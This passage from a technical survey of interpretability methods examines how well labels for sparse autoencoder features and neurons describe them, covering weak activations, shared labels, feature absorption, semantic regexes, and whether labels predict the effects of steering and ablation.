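where each P is the probability that the concept is present. The label for this neuron begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The method adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would improve the predictions too little. Weighted lists are less readable than phrases, but they make a claim about every strength of firing.

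In language models, a neuron's strongest activations may even reflect a concept other than its main one. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, sorted news stories by how strongly they activated individual neurons of a small Llama model. One neuron's typical activations came from stories about science and technology, such as new computer chips, but its strongest came from stories with a business angle, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi. A label based on the top examples would emphasise business and miss the neuron's main subject. For this neuron, the paper shows three stories at each of three activation levels, and several mix both subjects, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

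### Several labels for one feature

Another approach is to give each feature several labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model label each cluster. If the five labels are similar, the feature probably has one trigger. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning received labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

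To score a label, the researchers generated ten texts from it and computed the probability that such a text activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary text does. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five labels averaged 0.85, and the older single labels of Bills and colleagues averaged 0.64. The new method has an advantage in this comparison because it takes the highest of five scores. When the researchers gave each neuron five labels belonging to other neurons, the best still averaged 0.65. The average over all five of a neuron's own labels was also 0.65, about the same as for the single labels. So the method often finds one good label, but the results don't show that all five describe real triggers. For Gemma SAE features, the five labels averaged 0.43, which is below chance.

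Splitting a label into five can also divide the failure among the new labels without fixing it. One of the method's labels begins "Apologies, add-ins, testaments, descendants, grades" and continues for many more items, just listing what happened to be in the cluster.

The same work includes a rare comparison by activation level. The researchers repeated the procedure with texts from each quarter of the activation range.

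| Texts used to write the labels | Average score of the five labels |
|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.65 |
| Second quarter | 0.55 |
| Third quarter | 0.56 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.53 |
| Labels from other neurons | 0.52 |

Labels written from the texts that activated a neuron most weakly did barely better than labels from other neurons. This suggests that weak activations have little describable content, but the test is biased towards that result. An accurate label for a weak trigger produces texts that activate the neuron weakly, and weak activations are hard to distinguish from those on ordinary text. A fairer test would check whether the new texts activate the neuron within the same range as the texts used to write the label.

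### Rewording

Weak firings are also the most likely to disappear when someone rewords the text. For SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, Huang, Jiang and colleagues sorted firings by their distance above the cutoff and checked which survived a paraphrase. Of the firings nearest the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

At least 95% of common features' firings survived. For rare features, about 65% survived in Gemma 2 9B and 93% or more in a small Qwen model. "Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, so the averages leave out the many SAE features that are rarer still. The researchers also averaged the model's internal state over each text before applying the SAE, whereas labels usually describe firings on single tokens.

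*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) presents more favourable evidence. The paper selected features that fire more often on texts expressing a personality trait than on contrasting texts, then repeated the selection test after a language model had paraphrased all 500 pairs of texts for each trait. All five features still passed. The conscientiousness feature fired on 349 texts with the trait and 20 without it. The openness feature only just met the threshold, firing on 208 texts with the trait and 113 without it. These features respond to more than particular phrases, but passing requires only a difference between the two groups, so the agreeableness feature passed although it fired on fewer than half of the texts that expressed agreeableness. The test also doesn't track whether the same text still fires the feature after rewording, which is what continuity requires.

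### Whether a label may ignore weak firings

A defender of the "lighthouses" label could reply that weak firings are noise. The decoder directions in an SAE are not exactly perpendicular, so a state that strongly contains one concept can slightly activate features for others. On this view, we shouldn't expect a label to account for those slight activations.

This defence works if removing the weak firings doesn't change the model's output. Otherwise, those firings are part of what the feature does, and the label has to account for them.

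Oikarinen and Weng measured how much strong and weak activations contribute to a neuron's effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero, recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and error changed on every image, and added up the changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
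| 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

An image in the top tenth had about three times the average effect, but the other nine tenths together accounted for 69% of the total. One earlier labelling method used only the top 15 images, which correspond to the first row. SAE features may behave differently because they don't fire on most inputs.

There is less evidence from language models. Haider and colleagues suppressed a concept by changing a neuron only when its activation was in that concept's usual range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching the neuron off, which suggests that activations outside the range mattered for those concepts. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that removing SAE features tied to a single token affected the model's output even when their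 activations were in the weakest quarter, though removing stronger activations had a larger effect. The weak activations of such features probably concern the same token as the strong ones, so the result shows that weak activations can matter, but not that activations that don't fit the label do.

In a reply to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, one commenter said that removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones but still harms them, and suggested weighting firings by activation. It would be better to weight them by their measured effect. If e(t) is the change in the model's output when one removes the feature on text t, then

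effect-weighted purity = Σ e(t) over firing texts that fit the label / Σ e(t) over all firing texts

If the lighthouse feature's effect is proportional to its activation, this gives 0.36, and the label fails. If only the top tenth has any effect, it gives about 0.96, and the noise defence succeeds. Even then, the label should state its limit, as in "lighthouses, at activations above 6", because anyone using the feature to find lighthouses would otherwise have to read hundreds of texts about something else.

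### Which scores include weak firings

| Score | Firing texts it uses |
|---|---|
| Simulation on top-and-random texts | Almost only the strongest |
| Detection as Paulo and colleagues run it | Some from every tenth of the range |
| FADE's purity | Strong and weaker ones |
| Four-point rating of Templeton and colleagues | Any strength |
| Generation | Whatever the generator happens to write |
| High-and-low generation in *SAEExplainer* | Texts meant for the two ends of the range |
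| Agreement with a published label | None |
| Paraphrase test | Any strength |

Testing a label on generated texts is unpredictable here because, as EleutherAI notes, the generator may miss whole parts of a feature's activation distribution. In the *SAEExplainer* version, a language model writes some texts that should activate the feature strongly and others that should activate it weakly, and the test subtracts the second group's average activation from the first's. A large difference shows that the label separates strong firings from weak ones, but not whether it holds at intermediate strengths.

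Detection can also miss a narrow label, depending on how the researcher samples. The labels that van der Ben and colleagues compare come from each feature's ten strongest sentences, so a test that also drew its firing texts from the top would cover only the range the labeller saw. Sampling every band of firing strength solves this, but a single average over the bands can't distinguish a label like "lighthouses", which fits only the strongest firings, from one that is mediocre throughout. Reporting a separate score for each band shows the difference and requires no additional ratings.

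## Labels as a set: telling features apart and keeping relations between concepts

The tests so far evaluate each label separately, but people who use a feature dictionary use its labels together. Someone who searches for "deception" relies on the identity claim and probably also assumes that the feature fires on every kind of deception. Either assumption can be false even when the label scores well on its own. The identity claim depends on distinguishability, which is whether the labels tell features apart. The assumption about kinds of deception depends on relation preservation, which is whether the labels keep the relations between concepts.

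### 722 features with 235 labels

Distinguishability requires different features to have different labels. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this fails among labels that experts wrote by hand for SAE features of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The labels come from work by Marks and colleagues on circuits, which are groups of features that carry out a task together.

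The 722 features had 235 distinct labels. (The total of 722 is slightly uncertain because the paper's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747, and it mentions only one duplicate.) Of these features, 593, or 82.1%, shared their label with at least one other feature, and 40.3% shared it with at least nine others. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. In their notes, the experts recorded that some of these fire in "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts" and that others predict "are" or "were", but the label omits these differences.

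McCann expresses the loss in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. To pick out one feature among 722, a reader needs log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits. A label that n features share leaves log₂ n bits missing, which is 0 for a unique label and 6.66 for "plural nouns". The average over all features is

missing bits = Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

where the sum runs over the labels, n_a is the number of features with label a, and N is 722. "Plural nouns" contributes 101/722 × 6.66 = 0.93 bits, and all the labels together come to 2.85. The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what a reader needs. After reading a label, the reader is on average as uncertain as if seven features were equally likely, since 2^2.85 ≈ 7.2.

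Even if the experts had used all 235 labels equally often, the labels could have supplied only log₂ 235 = 7.88 bits. So 1.62 of the missing bits come from having too few labels, and 1.23 come from using some labels far more than others.

### Why detection scores miss collisions

A detection score depends only on one feature's label and activations, so the labels of other features cannot affect it. Suppose one feature fires on sums in euros, another fires on sums in dollars, and both are labeled "sums of money". Both can score close to 1, because randomly chosen texts on which they don't fire seldom mention money.

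McCann proves a formal version: if two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same test texts, any detection-style score gives them the same value. This result is weaker than it seems, because no description of inputs could distinguish two such features. The euro and dollar features are a more serious case because a better label would distinguish them, but the test doesn't show that one is needed.

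### The discrimination score

McCann's remedy is to test a label against the features that people are most likely to confuse with the labelled one. For a feature f, the procedure has five steps:

1. Record which texts in a reference collection fire each feature.
2. Find the k features whose firing texts overlap most with those of f, as measured by the Jaccard index.
3. For each of these neighbours g, draw m pairs of texts. The first text in a pair fires f but not g, and the second fires g but not f.
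4. Give a judge the label of f and ask how likely f is to fire on each text.
5. Compute the share of pairs in which the judge gives the first text the higher probability, and average it over the neighbours.

For the euro feature, a pair might be "forty euros" and "forty dollars". The label "sums of money" fits both equally well, so the judge can only guess. McCann expects a score of about 0.5 in such cases, but the published formula counts a tie as a failure and could give 0. Counting ties as one half fixes this. The label "sums in euros" would score 1.

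Averaging over neighbours can hide a collision. If a label separates its feature perfectly from seven neighbours and not at all from the eighth, the score is (7 + 0.5)/8 = 0.94. Reporting the lowest score for any neighbour as well would be safer. McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each and estimates that this takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. That looks too high, since 32 pairs contain 64 texts and the detection test of Paulo and colleagues uses 200. McCann has not run the score on any features, so we don't yet know how well judges handle such close pairs.

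McCann also proposes a correction that takes less compute, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This is hard to defend, because a useless but unique label with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 would score higher than an excellent label shared by two features, whose score would fall from 0.95 to 0.475. A labeller could also avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to make a label unique.

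### Objections to counting shared labels

One objection is that readers usually see where a feature is, so the label needn't give its location. McCann's counts include features from different layers and from different components within a layer, and they also show how much knowing the location would help.

| Label | Features | Combinations of layer and component | Features per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
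| singular nouns | 8 | 7 | 1.1 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 | 5.6 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 | 10 |

A feature's location (its layer and component) is nearly enough to tell apart the features labelled "singular nouns", but it doesn't help tell apart those labelled "she". McCann lists these counts for the fifteen most common labels. Even if the reader knew every feature's location, those fifteen labels alone would leave an average of at least 0.84 bits missing across the 722 features. Location can therefore supply at most about two of the 2.85 missing bits.

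The choice of features is a bigger problem for the headline figure of 82.1%. Marks and colleagues labelled features that matter for a few tasks, and the most common labels are all about nouns, verbs and pronouns. A random sample of 722 features would cover more subjects and probably share fewer labels, so 82.1% is not an estimate for dictionaries in general. However, labels for a whole dictionary also have to distinguish more features. Identifying one of 65,536 features takes 16 bits, and labelling the rest of the dictionary in the same style could increase the number of features called "plural nouns" above 101 but could not reduce it.

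A defender of shared labels could also say that "plural nouns" is true of all 101 features. It may be true in the sense that each of them fires only on plural nouns, which is purity. But if two features fire on different inputs, the label cannot match both exactly. Let J_f and J_g be the Jaccard indices between the label and each feature, and J_fg the index between the two features. Then

J_f + J_g ≤ 1 + J_fg

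If the euro and dollar features never fire on the same text, J_fg is 0, and the label's average index for the two features is at most 0.5. So when features with the same label fire on different inputs, the label must be inaccurate for at least one of them, usually because it is too broad. McCann treats collision as independent of such errors, but on the input side they overlap heavily. A discrimination score is useful because it is computed on texts that are likely to expose the error.

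If the features do fire on the same inputs, they may be duplicates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the usual check, which is to compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two directions coincide. Near-duplicates should have the same label, so a collision between them is evidence about the dictionary. McCann accepts that some collisions are harmless in this way but doesn't estimate how many.

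### When every A is a B

Relation preservation means that if every A is a B, a feature labelled B should fire on inputs that fit A. An ordinary sensitivity test can miss a violation. Suppose a feature labelled "dogs" fires on 970 of 1,000 texts about dogs, and the 30 it misses are all the texts about poodles. Its sensitivity is 0.97 overall but 0 for poodles. Someone who sees that the feature doesn't fire on a text about a poodle may wrongly conclude that the model hasn't detected a dog.

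Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found gaps of this kind in every SAE they tested. They studied the first letters of words because a word's first letter is not open to dispute. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of single-token words and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the letter from the model's internal state. For each letter, they searched Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on this model, for the feature that best matched the probe. No SAE's features were as accurate as the probes.

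One feature in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where another feature that fires on variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe's direction for S as the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the S direction as the first feature normally does.

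The researchers used ablation to check which feature the model relied on, measuring the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" feature lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by well under 0.5. When they removed only the part of the "short" feature that lies outside the S direction, the effect disappeared. For this word, the model gets the first letter from a feature whose label doesn't mention it. Each label looks right on its own, and readers can find the fault only by comparing the two.

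### Why training produces the gaps

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Let f₁ and f₂ be perpendicular unit vectors representing "starts with S" and "short". The concept "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
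| "Starts with S" feature | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ | 1 − δ |
| "Short" feature | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ | 1 |

On the word "short", the model's state is f₁ + f₂. The decoder returns (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁), which equals f₁ + f₂ for every value of δ, so the reconstruction is always perfect. But total activation falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Since training penalises total activation, it favours complete absorption (δ = 1).

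Experiments on artificial data with four concepts agree with the proof. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with a second, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped firing on inputs that contained both. If the strength of the general concept varied slightly, absorption was often partial. In one typical case, the general feature still fired, but at 0.22 instead of 1. A relation test that only checks whether the feature fires would pass this case, so it should also compare activation strengths.

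Chanin and colleagues measured the effect in real SAEs using words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but for which none of the main features for that letter activated. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had the largest ablation effect, by at least 1.0, and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. They consider this rate an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the role. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has moved the letter information away from the word itself.

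Absorption was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. According to *SAEBench* (2025), larger dictionaries generally make individual features easier to interpret, but can make concepts harder to isolate unless the SAE has a hierarchical design. Comparing dictionaries by average label score can therefore be misleading, because individual labels can improve while the relations between them get worse.

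### SAE designs that preserve relations

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to prevent absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries in which the first 2,048 features must reconstruct the model's state on their own, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If a more specific feature for "short" belongs only to a larger dictionary, the "starts with S" feature must still fire on "short", because the smaller dictionary would otherwise reconstruct it badly. They compared this design with BatchTopK, a standard SAE design, on Gemma 2 2B with about 40 features active per token.

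| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the model's state that the SAE reproduces | 72% | 70% |

These absorption rates come from the SAEBench version of the test, which replaces ablation with a direct measure of how much a feature contributes to the probe's direction (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). They are therefore not comparable with rates from the original test. The difference between 0.49 and 0.05 is probably too large to be noise, but smaller differences between designs are more doubtful. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that only seven of 34 measures could distinguish four similar Matryoshka SAEs with confidence, though the audit did not cover absorption.

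*Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that nesting also harms the general features, because the small inner dictionaries mix parts of specific concepts into them. This is roughly the opposite of absorption. A compromise between the standard and Matryoshka objectives did better than either on several measures.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, change the penalty instead. They argue that standard training favors absorption because it counts activation separately on each input. Their method adds a penalty for pairs of features with similar decoder directions, computed over a whole batch of inputs. For each feature, it squares the activations, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose five words start with S, one of them is "short", and every concept has strength 1. If decoder directions have length 1, an absorbing "short" feature fires at √2.

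| | Both features fire on "short" | Only the "short" feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty (total activation) | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 + √2 = 5.41 |
| Batch penalty | √5 + √1 = 3.24 | √4 + √2 = 3.41 |

The standard penalty favours absorption, and the batch penalty favours keeping the general feature active. The guarantee holds only when the general concept occurs often enough compared with the specific one. In the researchers' own SAEs, this condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs.

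A third design, from *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), makes the hierarchy explicit by giving each specific feature a general "parent" and letting the specific feature fire only if the parent fires. The design matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and produced more genuine general–specific pairs, although many of its features never fired. This rule alone wouldn't make labels faithful. If the "dogs" feature doesn't fire on a text about a poodle, the "poodles" feature can't fire either, so the pair looks consistent even though both labels fail on that text. A relation test should therefore start from texts that fit the label "poodles" rather than texts on which the "poodles" feature fires.

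Cao and colleagues also show why nobody should run the test backwards and infer a relation from firing patterns. Earlier work treated one feature as the parent of another if the quantity

inputs that fire both / inputs that fire the specific feature

was close to 1. By this standard, a feature that fired on 20% of all tokens, with no recognisable meaning, was the parent of many unrelated features. A feature for times such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it happened to fire weakly on those words. As in fuzzy systems, the implication runs only from words to sets, because sets can overlap or nest by accident.

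### Splitting

In feature splitting, several specific features replace a general one entirely. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They count a split when letting a probe use one more feature raises its F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second feature raised it by about 0.08.

Splitting breaks no relation if the labels are specific enough, because no feature is then labelled as covering every word that starts with L. If a labeller calls both features "starts with L", the labels collide and both are too broad. Some of the shared labels in McCann's data may have arisen this way, with the experts naming the general concept and putting the restriction only in their notes.

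The general concept can still matter to the model after its feature splits. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a dictionary with features for full stops, commas and question marks may have none for punctuation, even if the model treats punctuation as one category. They also describe how an SAE can combine independent concepts, so that a single "red triangle" feature takes the place of "red" and "triangle". This violates the logical view, because a text about a red triangle fits the labels "red" and "triangle" but may activate neither feature.

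### What a dictionary leaves out

Coverage is whether the concepts in a text have features and labels. If a search for "deception" finds nothing, the model may lack the concept, the SAE may not have learned a feature for it, or the feature may exist but have a bad label. The last explanation is plausible, given how few accurate labels Meng and colleagues found in their audit.

SAEs are likely to miss many concepts. According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an SAE for a language model always has fewer features than the model has concepts, though nobody knows how many that is. Training may also find it cheaper to leave specific concepts out. *HiPACE* (2026) compares one shared feature for "fruit" with separate features for k fruits that occur together. Using only the shared feature saves k − 1 activations, each at a penalty of λ, but loses the part of each fruit that "fruit" doesn't capture, at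 a cost of α² each. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when

λ > α² k / (k − 1)

*HiPACE* also calls this absorption, although here the general feature replaces the specific ones. The label "fruit" may then be accurate, but no label in the dictionary distinguishes apples from bananas.

Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers double the size of a dictionary, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

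*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) includes completeness among five criteria for a whole dictionary and uses reconstruction quality to estimate it. Reconstruction quality measures how much of the model's state has no feature, and therefore no label. But it can't show whether the right features fired, because absorption leaves reconstruction perfect, as proved above. The Matryoshka SAE had far fewer gaps in its general features even though its reconstruction was slightly worse.

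Counting labelled features can also mislead, because some features are much more active than others. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently firing features, out of thousands, supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features with the largest shares were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A researcher who reports that 90% of features have accurate labels should therefore also report those features' share of total activation.

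### Short labels and semantic regexes

Labellers want short labels, and designers of fuzzy systems want rules with few conditions, because both are easier to read. The experts' labels in McCann's data average 2.98 words, and 73% have three words or fewer. Labels this short leave little room to distinguish 101 kinds of plural noun. Absorption also makes accurate labels longer, since "starts with S" has to become "starts with S, except 'short'", with every other exception added too. A reasonable rule would be to add a condition only if it separates the feature from a neighbour or corrects an error about what activates it.

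*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text labels with a small formal language to try to make them both short and precise. The language resembles regular expressions, but some of its parts refer to meanings, so a judge model still has to decide what matches.

| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | [:symbol color:] | the exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | [:lexeme color:] | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
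| Field | [:field color:] | "red", "blue" and other colours |
| Context | @{:context politics:}([:symbol color:]) | "color" in political texts only |

A label can put parts in sequence, offer alternatives or make a part optional. For example, the sequence [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:] describes a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.".

The researchers had GPT-4o mini write and judge labels for 100 features per layer in three sets of SAEs. They compared semantic regexes with two common free-text methods, one following Bills and colleagues and the other following Paulo and colleagues. Accuracy was about the same overall. Semantic regexes were no worse than free text on FADE's clarity measure in all three sets, within a margin of 5%. On detection, the researchers could show this only for GPT-2.

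| | Semantic regex | Free text, first method | Free text, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in characters | 41 | 55 | 139 |
| Same label from different examples of one feature | 33.6% | 12.2% | 0.0% |

The last row complicates McCann's prediction that machine-written labels collide at least as often as human ones. McCann counts only identical labels, so a method that almost never repeats a label would show almost no collisions, even if hundreds of its labels meant the same thing. In an example from Boggust and colleagues, two features from different layers both fire on the word "Advertisement". Their free-text labels are "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", while the semantic regex for both is [:symbol Advertisement:]. Counting collisions accurately in free text would require comparing the labels' meanings.

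However, consistent labels don't necessarily distinguish features. A method that labeled every feature "words" would be perfectly consistent. Boggust and colleagues measured how often one feature gets the same label twice, but not how often two different features get the same label by mistake. The discrimination score could test for such mistakes in both semantic regexes and free-text labels.

In one study, 24 AI experts read a label and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. They did at least as well with semantic regexes as with free-text labels on 9 of 12 features. Extra words in the free-text labels sometimes misled them. For example, one feature activates on variants of "expected to", but its free-text label added that the phrase expresses anticipation. One participant wrongly assumed that the feature would ignore "the meaning of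 the phrase expected to".

Some semantic regexes were too short. One feature fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its label, [:field musician:], also covers the word "guitarist". Another feature fires on days of the week within sentences, but its label, [:field days of the week:], led many participants to write just "Monday", which barely activated the feature. Features in later layers of the models needed labels with more parts, and more abstract parts, so a fixed length limit would do the most harm there.

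A formal language could also make it easier to test whether labels keep the relations between concepts. Anything that matches [:symbol color:] also matches [:lexeme color:], and adding a context always narrows a label. A program could find such pairs in a dictionary and check whether the feature with the broader label fires on texts that fit the narrower one. A judge would still have to decide which label is more general for a pair like [:field dog:] and [:field poodle:].

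## Labels and what the feature does to the output

A fuzzy rule has a condition and a consequence, and the consequence can't be inferred from the condition alone. In the heating example, the condition "temperature is cold" leads to full heater power. Someone who saw only "cold" might wrongly conclude that the rule makes rooms colder. Most feature labels give only the condition, yet people use them to predict the effect of steering or ablating the feature.

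### The missing premise

Suppose an engineer finds a feature labelled "war" and amplifies it to make a model write about war, or ablates it to make the model stop. The engineer's prediction needs four premises:

1. The feature fires on texts about war.
2. Later parts of the model use what the feature adds to the internal state.
3. They use it to make the output more about war.
4. They do so in the contexts and at the strengths of the intervention, and no other feature makes up for the change.

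A label such as "texts about war" describes only what the feature fires on, and most scores test only that. Readers can easily assume, without noticing, that the feature also makes the model more likely to write about war, because the same word can describe both what a feature detects and what it promotes. If that assumption is false, steering with the feature has an effect that readers wouldn't expect from the label. If the model doesn't use the feature at all, steering at ordinary strengths does nothing.

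### The audit of GPT-2 XL labels

Huang and colleagues tested separately whether neurons fire as their labels describe and whether the model uses them accordingly. They drew 300 labels at random from the highest-scoring 0.6% of all GPT-2 XL labels, the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

The researchers used the observational test to check for both kinds of error. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit a label and put each into a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for words that fired the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fit the label. When they checked the test sentences by hand, over 95% were valid.

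The labels had an average F1 of 0.56, with a sensitivity of 0.64 and a purity of 0.50. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0, so the real labels contained information, but they were wrong too often to rely on. Labels with higher simulation scores did no better (correlation −0.1), although the narrow range of scores in the sample would weaken any correlation. Huang and colleagues point out that the few random texts in a simulation test seldom expose a label that is too broad.

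Some of the errors would also mislead anyone trying to predict how a feature affects the output. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes" fired just as readily on words like "drastic" and "enormous". Of 100 labels that missed some firings, at least six left out the opposites of the words they named. If a neuron fires on both "minor" and "drastic", its label gives no reason to expect that amplifying it will make changes sound smaller.

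The intervention test required a task that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is". The researchers ran the model on "The year after 2000 is" and recorded the activations of some neurons. They then ran it on "The year after 2023 is", replacing those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. This is called an interchange intervention, and the score is the share of text pairs for which the answer changes as expected.

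The researchers treated similar labels as one concept, so "two-digit numbers" and "numerical values related to quantity" both counted as numbers. Their concepts covered about 80,000 labels, 27% of the total, and each concept had two tasks. In each layer they swapped a growing share of the neurons, chosen at random, by their labels, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant words.

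Neurons chosen by label did about as well as random neurons on most tasks. Only neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better, and even they did far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

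These labels are not a sound basis for choosing which neurons to edit. The result is weaker evidence against any individual label, because a neuron might push the output slightly in the labelled direction without changing the answer. Rewording the labels would not help where the model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons. Choosing neurons by activation worked well, so the activation patterns contained useful evidence about which neurons mattered that the labels left out.

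### Features that detect and features that promote

Many SAE features don't promote what they detect either, although they are meant to be better units than neurons. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured what 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models detect and what they promote. For each feature, they applied the model's output matrix, which turns internal states into a score for each token, to the feature's decoder direction and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises a token from the list in the model's predictions after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

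Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late layers, while both were low in the middle layers. One early feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A late feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

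The label "primary" accurately describes what activates the feature. Amplifying the feature seems to make the model continue the text as if the previous word were "primary", which is often followed by "school". Some features with high scores on both sides behave the same way. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model repeatedly write "lenses".

Arad and colleagues improved steering by discarding features with low output scores. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. (Their headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares their results with lower scores that another team had reported.)

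If detecting and promoting are largely separate, labels that predict firing well should be a poor guide to steering. Wang and colleagues tested this with their 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on each of three models. For each SAE, they averaged the detection scores of 1,000 labels and steered with 100 of the labelled features. A judge gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the labelled concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

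The rank correlation of 0.298 means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with better-scoring labels also steered better, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. Among SAEs with about 520 active features per token it was −0.22, but with only 15 SAEs at each level of sparsity, that value is compatible with no correlation.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that, when amplified, most changed how confident the model was about the next token. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when they selected by output score. They report an average advantage of 52.5% over the output score, although their averages for the three models imply advantages of 13% to 41%. An SAE's gain from this selection was unrelated to how well its labels scored (correlation −0.07).

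These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they can't show whether the better-scoring labels within one SAE predict effects better. Paulo and colleagues have evidence closer to that question. They found a weak negative correlation between input-based scores and causal role, as Arad and colleagues note.

### Why activation data cannot settle the effect

More or better activating texts won't necessarily supply the missing premise. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that activation data generally leave the effect of an intervention open. Let H be the model's internal state, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of an answer, and Δ(H) the change that the intervention makes to the state. For small changes, the average effect is

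α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where the gradient ∇F(H) shows how fast the output changes as the state moves in each direction, and E is the average over prompts.

Natural texts show the value of F only at states that natural texts produce. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and every natural text has h₂ = 0. If the output equals h₁ on every natural text, the data fit F = h₁, F = h₁ + 5h₂ and F = h₁ − 5h₂ equally well. Raising h₂ by 1 would leave the output unchanged in the first case, raise it by 5 in the second and lower it by 5 in the third. The general proof likewise adds a term to F that is zero on every natural state. This changes no statistic computed from the data, but the effect of the intervention can take any value, positive or negative. A label written from top-activating texts relies on the same kind of data, so it has the same limit.

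The proof applies only when the average change an intervention makes isn't a combination of differences between natural states. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside such combinations, but they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and a larger collection would cover more directions. The limit also doesn't apply to researchers who have the model's weights, because they can compute the gradient directly with one backward pass per prompt.

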